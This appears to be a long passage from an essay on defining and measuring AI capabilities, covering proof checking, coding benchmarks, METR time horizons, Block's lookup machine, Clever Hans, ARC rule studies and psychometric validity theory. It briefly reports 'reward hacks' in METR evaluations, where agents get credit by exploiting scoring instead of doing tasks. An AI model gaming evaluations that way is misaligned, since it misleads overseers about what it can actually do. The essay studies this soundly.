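The checked statement may also be narrower than the claims around it. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere in topology but not in smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof that one such sphere exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many, which this proof does not establish.

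Mathematicians often want more from a proof than correctness. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the write-up of an AI-generated proof buries the interesting ideas, and that the Lean version doesn't provide any understanding. Someone who defines capabilities by results can accept this and count a clear explanation as a further result. Readers can judge whether an explanation helps them without knowing how the model produced it.

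A checked proof is a single result, whereas a capability is something a system has reliably. A checker can also improve reliability by filtering out failures. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of a certain kind of theorem on 1% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With a checker and enough computing power for that many attempts, the system will almost always produce a valid proof, even though nearly all of the model's individual attempts fail.

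Defining a capability by results therefore requires specifying the whole system and its budget. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its built-in tools, partly because people will use it that way. They admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Software and the length of tasks

Automated tests cannot fully establish that a software change is good. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correct code is now the minimum. Their benchmark, from the software company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a change into the project. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, because the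 changes were of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how that version graded each change, using tests the model had not seen and a maintainer's rubric that covered the code's behaviour, its style, the project's conventions and whether the change broke anything else. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November, reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

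Style and readability are properties of the finished code, and they matter to whoever has to change it next, so FrontierCode still measures results when it grades them. But its rubric is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide, so its link to the criterion is less direct than a proof checker's.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts results on a scale that does not depend on the marking scheme of any one benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. It is not the time the model itself spends, which is usually much shorter. METR times skilled people on the tasks, runs the model six times on each one, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. A simple curve of this kind is:

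ln[P / (1 − P)] = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes on the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the drop in the log odds each time the task length doubles. If h is two hours and b is 0.6, the model has a 35% chance of success on a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The equation resembles Fischer's linear logistic model, with human time as the only feature that determines difficulty. Unlike the number of rules in a matrix item, human time doesn't explain why a task is hard.

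AI time horizons have grown quickly. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives two seconds for GPT-2, about two hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A more recent estimate, in *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, implies a doubling about every 3.6 months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) helps explain why. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

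### What a claim about results still has to prove

A tester who makes no claim about process still has to show that the test items sample the domain, that the score records the result, and that the system will succeed again.

Sampling was easy for three-digit multiplication because there was a complete list of items, but no such list exists for software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark of 500 real problems, all from 12 open-source Python projects. A high score on these is weak evidence of how well a model would work on, say, a bank's payment system. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program cannot score.

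Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They argue that if a system keeps passing, any undiscovered failures will eventually be too unusual to matter in practice. This is reasonable if the testers look where failures are likely, but a thousand new tasks similar to the old ones would add little.

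Items can also be unrepresentative because a model was trained on them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company had stopped using the benchmark, partly because models had been trained on some of its problems. On the results view, memorization is a problem because it makes the sample misleading, even if nobody objects to it as a process. A remembered fix works as well as a new one, but users want fixes for bugs that nobody has solved yet. Suppose a model fixes 95% of the problems it was trained on and 60% of those it wasn't, and that it was trained on a third of the test. It will score about 72%, but users should expect it to fix about 60% of their new bugs.

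OpenAI also found that the score often failed to record the result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each problem in the benchmark has two sets of automated tests. Tests in one set fail until the problem is fixed, while those in the other check that the fix has not broken anything else. OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark partly to deal with tests so specific that they rejected correct solutions.

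Its later audit covered 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty marking could account for most of the remaining failures. Any one model may still have passed some of the 82, because a model can pass an overly strict test by writing exactly what the test checks for. This is easier for a model that has memorized the original fix.

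Leaked problems raise scores and strict tests lower them, so without knowing the size of each effect, nobody can tell whether 80.9% is too high or too low. The benchmark's successor, SWE-Bench Pro, is also flawed. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks.

Automated tests can also accept work that they should reject. METR looks for "reward hacks", runs in which an agent gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. McClelland expected this kind of faking wherever a test is only indirectly linked to its criterion. Software flags suspicious runs, and people then review them and correct the scores. Reviewers often need to look at how the agent worked to catch reward hacks, so evidence about process can be useful even when the claim is only about results.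 The capability is still defined by results, because the agent loses credit for failing to do the task, not for using the wrong method.

Finally, a claim about capability may depend on whether success will recur. One success may be enough for some claims, such as that a model can cross a danger threshold, but an employer usually needs reliability. An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But repeated attempts would barely help GPT-5 with the third of tasks that it always fails.

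To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent tasks without a failure, which is more than METR's entire set. METR gives the number of tasks required as one reason for not reporting a 99% horizon. Even a perfect run on 300 tasks would support the 99% figure only for tasks drawn from the same source. A maintainer who adopts the system will use it on later bugs, some of them in code written after the test was made.

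## The case for defining capabilities by process

People who define capabilities by process can deny a capability to a system that gets every result right. In 1981 Ned Block argued that even a perfect record in conversation would not prove intelligence, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first improves on Turing's test. Simple programs can fool a human judge, and a judge may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore drops the judge and considers defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

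He then describes a machine that has this capacity. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block supposes that programmers list all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After each further sentence from the interrogator, it does the same with the listed conversations that match the whole exchange so far, so it can reply sensibly to anything for an hour.

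The argument has three premises. First, the number of possible conversations of a fixed length is finite. Second, a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer for any logically possible machine, even one nobody could build. Third, this machine is not intelligent; Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If all three are true, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and the machine must lack something in its internal processing.

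The third premise rests on intuition, which Block supports with a story about chess. A man plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His chess is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his intelligence. Likewise, the lookup machine repeats what its programmers thought of. But Block thinks the root of the problem is the machine's elementary processing, not the copying. In his view, the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident.

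An obvious objection to Block's machine is that it is physically impossible. Block himself estimates that an hour allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. Speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber assumed an extremely dense memory, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and required signals to cross the machine in time to be useful. The limit was about 27 seconds, or under six seconds for a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic memory. Shieber concluded that Block's objection to Turing's test fails.

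Block's answer relies on the second premise. A comment posted under the name NedBlock (2010) reads, "Of course the machine is impossible but that is OK". The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a logically possible counterexample refutes it. Block also suggested that a smaller vocabulary might make the machine more feasible, but halving the information in each second of speech would only raise Shieber's limit to a little under a minute.

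Block and Shieber can both be right. Block refutes the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to converse sensibly. Shieber shows that someone who talks to a real machine for an hour need not worry that it is looking up whole conversations. Benchmarks offer less protection against lookup than conversations, because their items are fixed in advance and often public, and memorizing the answers to 500 published questions takes very little storage.

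The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition should also require a system to avoid explosive growth in the resources it needs, which would exclude the lookup machine. Block replied that anyone who adds this requirement accepts his main point, because it is a condition on how the system works.

### Clever Hans and shortcut learning

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports tests in which Hans had to tap the number on a card. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when no person present knew it. In another test, his owner whispered one number in his ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 right when they repeated the sums with the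 answers known.

Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The questioners were giving him cues without meaning to. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up when he reached the right number, which stopped him.

Hans achieved the result his audiences saw. But his failures were results too, so a results-based definition could exclude him by requiring correct answers to sums that nobody present had solved. His case therefore doesn't prove Block's thesis. It is better evidence that suspicions about process help a tester choose which results to check. The checks also have to be reliable. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Pfungst often could not tell whether Hans had peeped. Counting those doubtful tests as "not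 seen" would have made Hans appear to be right about 53% of the time without visible cues.

Neural networks can succeed in a similar way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the stars were larger. New test pictures with the same layout also fit all three rules. The network had learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the answer.

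This happens because training favours any rule that separates the examples, and the examples do not show which rule the designer intended. More data may not help if the misleading pattern is common in the world. Cows in photographs, for example, usually stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and using that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

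A shortcut, like the recall model's stored products, is a fault only relative to some wider domain. Experiments are needed to determine how well knowing a model's shortcut predicts its failure on new kinds of cases.

### Skill and how a system acquired it

The AI researcher François Chollet applied a process view to learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how difficult it is to generalize to the tasks. Under this definition, skill is only the output of intelligence. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can barely generalize.

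Suppose one learner reaches 95% on three-digit multiplication after seeing 1,000 examples, while another reaches the same score by storing 676,000 products. They are equally skilled, but the second needed 676 times as many examples. A pocket calculator needs no examples, because an engineer built the procedure into it. Counting only examples would rank the calculator as the most efficient learner of the three, so Chollet's measure has to control for built-in knowledge as well as experience.

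Chollet's definition is based on how efficiently a system turns experience into broad skill. It does not specify a mechanism, since several might do this well. Nor does it measure skill alone, because developers could then raise a system's score by supplying more data. In principle, researchers can compare efficiency across people and machines that work quite differently.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from outcomes to processes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet calling intelligence "a process", and suggests that he means the process of acquiring skill. Strictly speaking, efficiency is a relation between what goes into learning and what comes out. Measuring it requires evidence about how a system was built and trained, but not about how the system arrives at its answer to any particular item.

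For commercial language models, outsiders rarely have that evidence. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses unfamiliar puzzles to try to avoid this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Solving them requires only basic prior knowledge, such as of objects, numbers and simple geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that a definition built around such puzzles may measure aptitude for the puzzles instead of general intelligence.

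### Right answers from unintended rules

An ARC score is still a measure of skill. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the puzzles, and a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 88% of a different set at its high-effort setting. Neither figure shows whether the solver used the kind of rule Chollet had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* by asking models to state their rules.

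Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people solved 91% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%. Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which much stronger models have since overtaken. The models received each puzzle either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images, and had to return a finished grid and a rule in words. For comparison, the researchers used the answers and rules that people working online from images had given in the 2023 study. They counted only first attempts, which lowered the human score to 73%.

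At medium reasoning effort and without tools, o3 solved 77% of the text puzzles, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. On images, all three solved between 4% and 6%. Letting the models run Python code raised o3's score on images to 29% but made little difference to the other two.

The researchers then sorted the rules into three kinds. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and a wrong rule does not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but is unintended, because the digits are arbitrary labels.

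The table gives the results at medium effort with Python available. The last three columns are percentages of the correct grids and exclude rules that the researchers could not classify.

| Solver and input | Puzzles solved (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
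| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
| People, images | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers on text came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% for people. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the human rules. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, which seems unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

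The people also worked from images, and someone given only rows of digits might well notice patterns in the digits too. The comparison on images is fairer in this respect, and o3's figure there is 30%. The image figures for Gemini and Claude mean little because they are based on only 28 and 33 correct grids.

When the puzzles were shown as images, the models often found the intended rule but failed to produce the correct grid. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles and solved 29%, while Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. Many of the failures seem to come from misreading the image, such as getting the size of the grid wrong. A definition based on process would therefore sometimes credit a model with an ability that its score does not reflect.

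All of this depends on how reliably a model's stated rule indicates the rule it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether the grids matched the stated rules, and more than 90% did for every model on both text and images. But when two rules produce the same grid, a match cannot show which one the model followed. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to return the middle colour. Claude's rule was to order the rarest colours by digit and return the second, which also gave the right answer.

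Wrong answers are better evidence of whether o3 used the rules it stated. When o3 got a text puzzle wrong, it stated an unintended rule 52% of the time. Only about 2% of its text grids failed to match their stated rules, so in most of these cases o3's wrong grid was the one its stated rule produces. That would be a strange coincidence if o3 had used the intended rule and merely described it badly.

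When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall share of rules in each category hardly changed. These shares therefore describe a model's general tendencies rather than a fixed method for each puzzle. Classifying the rules also took judgment, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them.

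In a preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". The model's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made the model rely on the digits, though the symbols may just be harder for it to process.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each puzzle. They tested only models with published weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The two percentages would be about the same if, on each puzzle, a model either applied the right rule perfectly or had no useful rule. The gap suggests that many of the models' rules work on only some grids. Mistakes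 in applying correct rules could also explain much of the gap, since a model that had the right rule for every puzzle but a 10% chance of getting each grid wrong would complete only about 35% of the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the networks' internal patterns. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar patterns, even when their rules were very different. The patterns corresponded more closely to these operations than to ConceptARC's concepts. The models therefore seem to form abstractions, but not mainly the ones the benchmark's designers intended. Because the study analysed accuracy and internal patterns instead of stated rules, it does not show whether newer models rely less on unintended rules.

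### Human-like, intended or general?

Beger and colleagues describe the unintended rules as mismatched with rules based on human-like abstract reasoning, not as incorrect, which raises the question of why a machine should reason like a human. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy merely because it differs from the human one. In their example, a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add even if people use a different algorithm, but a giant table of memorized sums cannot, because it doesn't cover new cases. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but not that other systems must share human mechanisms.

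Block had anticipated this objection. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. Denying that they were intelligent, he wrote, "would be crude human chauvinism". His argument requires only that at least one kind of processing does not count as intelligent, so it allows intelligent beings to work in different ways.

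Some unintended rules are better than others when judged by whether they are general instead of whether they are human-like. Gemini's rule about colour digits is not general, because relabelling the colours could change its answer. Claude's rule for a puzzle about overlapping shapes was not general either. It identified the bottom shape by how thinly its cells were spread, which worked on all of the puzzle's test grids but would fail on slightly different shapes.

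In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. A path to the edge is a sound test of being outside a closed shape, though few people would describe "outside" this way. But the rule would not erase the middle cell of a solid three-by-three magenta block outside the shape, because that cell touches no black cell. Beger and colleagues count all three rules as unintended, but only the first two rely on an irrelevant feature.

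Asking whether a system uses the intended rule supports a narrower claim about the test. If the designer says that a score measures the use of a particular concept, right answers that rely on a different rule are evidence against that interpretation, however well the other rule works. But Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Generality is the most defensible requirement, but it brings the process view close to the results view. If a rule is general because it gives right answers across a stated domain, then a results-based definition can also require generality by covering that whole domain, as with the shop that needed six-digit products. Process would then be evidence of the capability rather than part of its definition.

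The two views still disagree about Block's machine. Nothing anyone could type within the hour is new to the machine, so Millière and Rathkopf's reason for dismissing a table of sums does not apply. Block denies that the machine is intelligent because its processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, but he admits he cannot say much about what this richness is. Chollet's definition gives a clearer reason, which is that the machine has acquired no skill of its own, because its programmers supplied every reply in advance.

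## The causal-realist case: the attribute must produce the score

Block and Chollet were defining intelligence. Psychometricians have a related dispute about what it takes for a test to measure intelligence, or any other attribute. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because temperature exists and variations in it change the height of the mercury.

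Denny Borsboom gives a longer version of the argument in the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. A test can't measure an attribute that doesn't exist. If the attribute exists but doesn't affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing.

This position is realist because it requires the attribute to exist whether or not anyone tests for it. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that a test can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. Scientific realism is roughly the view that the unobservable things in good scientific theories exist. Cronbach and Meehl's account requires only that scores relate to one another as the constructs do in the theory. Borsboom objects that psychological theories are too loose for this requirement to pick out a single attribute. If intelligence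 is whatever is associated with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, years of schooling might fit that description too.

Borsboom also treats validity as a property of the test, whereas most theorists treat it as a property of an interpretation. One of Borsboom's examples is a test that tells people to write down a number between 70 and 130. There is excellent evidence for the interpretation that the answers measure no psychological attribute, but nobody would call the test valid. The two usages nearly agree for interpretations of the form "this test measures reasoning", because the test is valid in Borsboom's sense exactly when the interpretation is true. The remaining difference is between an interpretation being true and its being well supported. Borsboom compares validity to truth and uses "validation" for the work of finding out whether a test is valid.

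### Why a correlation is not enough

In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything it correlates with. Borsboom points out that in the social sciences nearly everything correlates a little with everything else, so by Guilford's definition every test would be slightly valid for almost everything.

Even a perfect correlation between a score and an attribute would not show that the score measures the attribute. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning both depend on how strong the discharge is and how far away it happens. If the two correlated perfectly, someone with a microphone could predict how bright each flash was, but the microphone would still be measuring sound, since its reading would not change if a wall hid the flash.

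Correlations also depend on who or what takes the test. An error-free ruler's readings correlate perfectly with the true lengths of rods that differ in length. If the rods are all the same length, there is no correlation to calculate, but the ruler works just as well. Similarly, a multiplication test may be valid for identical pocket calculators even though they all get the same score. On the causal account, this is because a calculator with a faulty circuit would score lower.

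Borsboom's last example is that height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but bathroom scales do not measure height. The example is a good argument against the correlational view, but it also reveals a problem with the causal definition. Tall people weigh more partly because they are tall. Height exists, and differences in height cause differences in the readings, so bathroom scales seem to meet both conditions for measuring height.

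Elsewhere in the same chapter, Borsboom describes a valid test as one that conveys the effect of the intended attribute and blocks the influence of many others. This suggests a way to repair the causal account. Among people of the same weight, height makes no difference to the reading on the scales, so height affects the reading only through weight. A satisfactory causal account therefore has to describe how the attribute affects the score, not just show that it does.

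### Rules on a balance scale

Borsboom and colleagues similarly conclude that validation research should study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores, instead of the attribute's relations with other attributes. In Embretson's terms, they prioritize construct representation over nomothetic span.

One of their examples is a task from research on child development. A child sees a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the centre, and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules:

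- Rule I: compare the weights and ignore the distances.
- Rule II: compare the weights, and compare the distances only if the weights are equal.
- Rule III: compare both, and guess if one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

Suppose a test has 24 items, four of each of the six types below. If children apply their rules without slips, and those who guess pick each of the three answers equally often, we would expect these numbers of right answers.

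| Item type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, equal distances | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unequal weights, equal distances | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal weights, unequal distances | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conflict, side with more weight goes down | 4 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Conflict, side with more distance goes down | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Conflict, beam balances | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 4 |
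| Total | 12 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Children who use Rule II have the same expected total as children who use Rule III, so the total is a poor guide to which rule a child follows. The pattern of right and wrong answers is a much better guide. On conflict items where the heavier side goes down, a child who uses the primitive Rule I gets everything right, while a child who uses the more advanced Rule III gets only a third right. A theory on which children have more or less of one ability would not predict this reversal.

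The attribute in this example is the rule a child uses. If Siegler is right, the rules exist, children differ in which one they use, and those differences cause the different patterns of answers. A psychologist can therefore argue that the test is valid without correlating its scores with anything else.

Data can also show where the theory is wrong. *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* reports a study of 191 people aged 6 to 22. Siegler's model implies that young adults should be slower than children on certain problems, presumably because their rules involve more steps. The response times supported this prediction, but they also led to a change in Rule II. People who use it seem to always notice the distances, though they don't always apply them correctly.

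*Validity is a Theoretical Problem* argues that validation by correlation is circular when researchers define the construct by those same correlations. Siegler's rules avoid this circularity because they predict answers to particular items.

### Differences between test-takers

In the balance-scale example, each child has a rule in mind and follows it. Borsboom's theory doesn't always require a mechanism like this inside every test-taker, or the same mechanism in all of them. Its definition concerns variations, which in psychological testing are usually differences between people. Borsboom claims that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores, but denies that this commits anyone to saying that John's intelligence causes John's score.

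*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) makes the distinction precise. In a standard statistical model of general intelligence, a score of 1 for John means only that about 84% of the population are below him. His score could fall to 0 because he became less able, or because everyone else improved by one standard deviation while he stayed the same. Whether John smokes, by contrast, does not depend on other people.

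Borsboom compares this to a cycling race. Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. If someone else had ridden faster, Nibali would have finished second and not won it, even if he had ridden exactly as he did.

Two test-takers can have the same level of an attribute for different reasons. One person may be tall because of genes and another because of diet, and a tape measure is valid for both. The causal theory therefore requires an explanation of how differences in scores arise, but it does not by itself require human-like processing. The explanation could involve several processes, none of which people use.

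Borsboom's 2015 article argues that a reading purely in terms of differences is logically possible, but calls it unsatisfying. Psychologists who look for genes for intelligence, or study the effect of drugs on depression, want to know what happens inside people. Someone who wants to predict how one particular AI system will behave has the same reason to be dissatisfied. A ranking of models, for example, would not show how well the procedural model does on six-digit products.

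### What varies among AI models

AI models differ in many ways at once. Some have more parameters, some were trained on more text or different text, and some had extra training on problems like those in the benchmark. All of these differences are real, and all probably cause differences in scores. Read literally, the definition would make a reasoning benchmark valid for measuring the number of parameters, just as it would make bathroom scales valid for measuring height.

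A larger network may score higher because it draws better inferences, in which case the benchmark measures reasoning, or because it remembers more problems that resemble the test items, in which case the benchmark measures memory.

The two invented multiplication models show that what a test measures can depend on the population of models tested. Recall models differ in the share of products they have stored. Raising that share from 80% to 90% raises the expected three-digit score from 92.8% to 98.1%. Procedural models differ in how often they make slips. The same 1,000 items would therefore measure storage in the first population and reliable execution in the second. In a mixed population, a five-point gap between two models could come from either, so a causal realist should hesitate to say that the test measures one attribute called "multiplication ability".

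In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues build on Borsboom's account by distinguishing validity potential from realised validity. A benchmark may have the potential to measure a general procedure but fail to realise that potential among models that have seen the answers.

One attribute that varies in both populations is the share of all 810,000 three-digit products that a model gets right. This share is the outcome-defined construct. But it is odd to say that it causes the score, because the sampled products are among the 810,000. Random sampling connects the score to the share. Borsboom thinks a causal reading of this sort of sampling is not difficult to construct, but that reading seems strained, and a claim about three-digit products doesn't need it. The causal theory fits claims about process much more naturally.

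AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can build the test-takers. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) proposes a minimal causal condition for measurement and defines causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, changing the attribute would change the score. A developer could train two copies of a network on identical data, except that one copy also sees the benchmark's answers. Any difference in scores beyond the usual variation between training runs would be an effect of seeing the answers. Testing the effect of reasoning this way would be harder, since training that improves a model's reasoning would probably also change what it knows and how it lays out its answers.

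### Measurements and indexes

Most AI developers report scores on many benchmarks, and readers like to combine them. Whether the combined figure measures anything depends on the direction of causation between the attribute and the scores.

In a reflective model, the attribute causes the scores. A simple version is

xⱼ = λⱼθ + eⱼ

where xⱼ is the score on test j, θ is the attribute, λⱼ is how strongly that score responds to it, and eⱼ is everything that affects only test j. If all the variables are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Suppose four tests have λs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two should correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, which multiply to 0.3024. The first and third should correlate at 0.63 and the second and fourth at 0.48, which also multiply to 0.3024. Real data may not obey this equality, so the model can fail.

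*Toward a causal interpretation of the common factor model* argues that reading θ as a cause explains the correlations among the tests instead of just summarizing them, and justifies the assumption that the tests are unrelated once θ is fixed. The argument applies only where there is good reason to expect a common cause.

A formative model runs the other way:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here the scores make up the composite C, and each w is a chosen weight. Borsboom's example is socio-economic status, built from salary, education and quality of neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status on this formula, but a higher composite score does not cause a pay rise. Borsboom calls such a composite an index, not a measurement. Its ingredients are a matter of convention and usefulness. One can still ask about the validity of the ingredients, for example whether "What is your annual income?"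 measures income.

An average over many benchmarks is an index in this sense. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 50% on history, and another scores 70% on both. Both average 70%, but if coding counts double, the first model leads by 76.7% to 70%. No further fact about the models determines which weighting is correct, though a software company will want coding to count for more. The average also can't explain why the first model is good at coding, because the coding score is part of it. An index can still be useful, like the Apgar score for newborn babies.

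Letting a computer choose the weights doesn't turn an index into a measurement. Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in a set of scores. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) complains that psychologists treat these sums as causes. Personality researchers kept finding five components in their data and described them as biologically based tendencies. When one team tested a reflective model, in which five factors cause the scores, it did not fit, even though the tests had been designed around the earlier components. The team concluded that the method of testing the model was flawed, but Borsboom thought psychologists had misinterpreted the components. Anyone who extracts the first component from a table of benchmark scores and calls it "general capability" is open to the same criticism.

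A reflective model that did fit would be better evidence, but it would not identify the cause. A common factor in benchmark scores might reflect how much computing power each developer could afford.

### Objections from theory and practice

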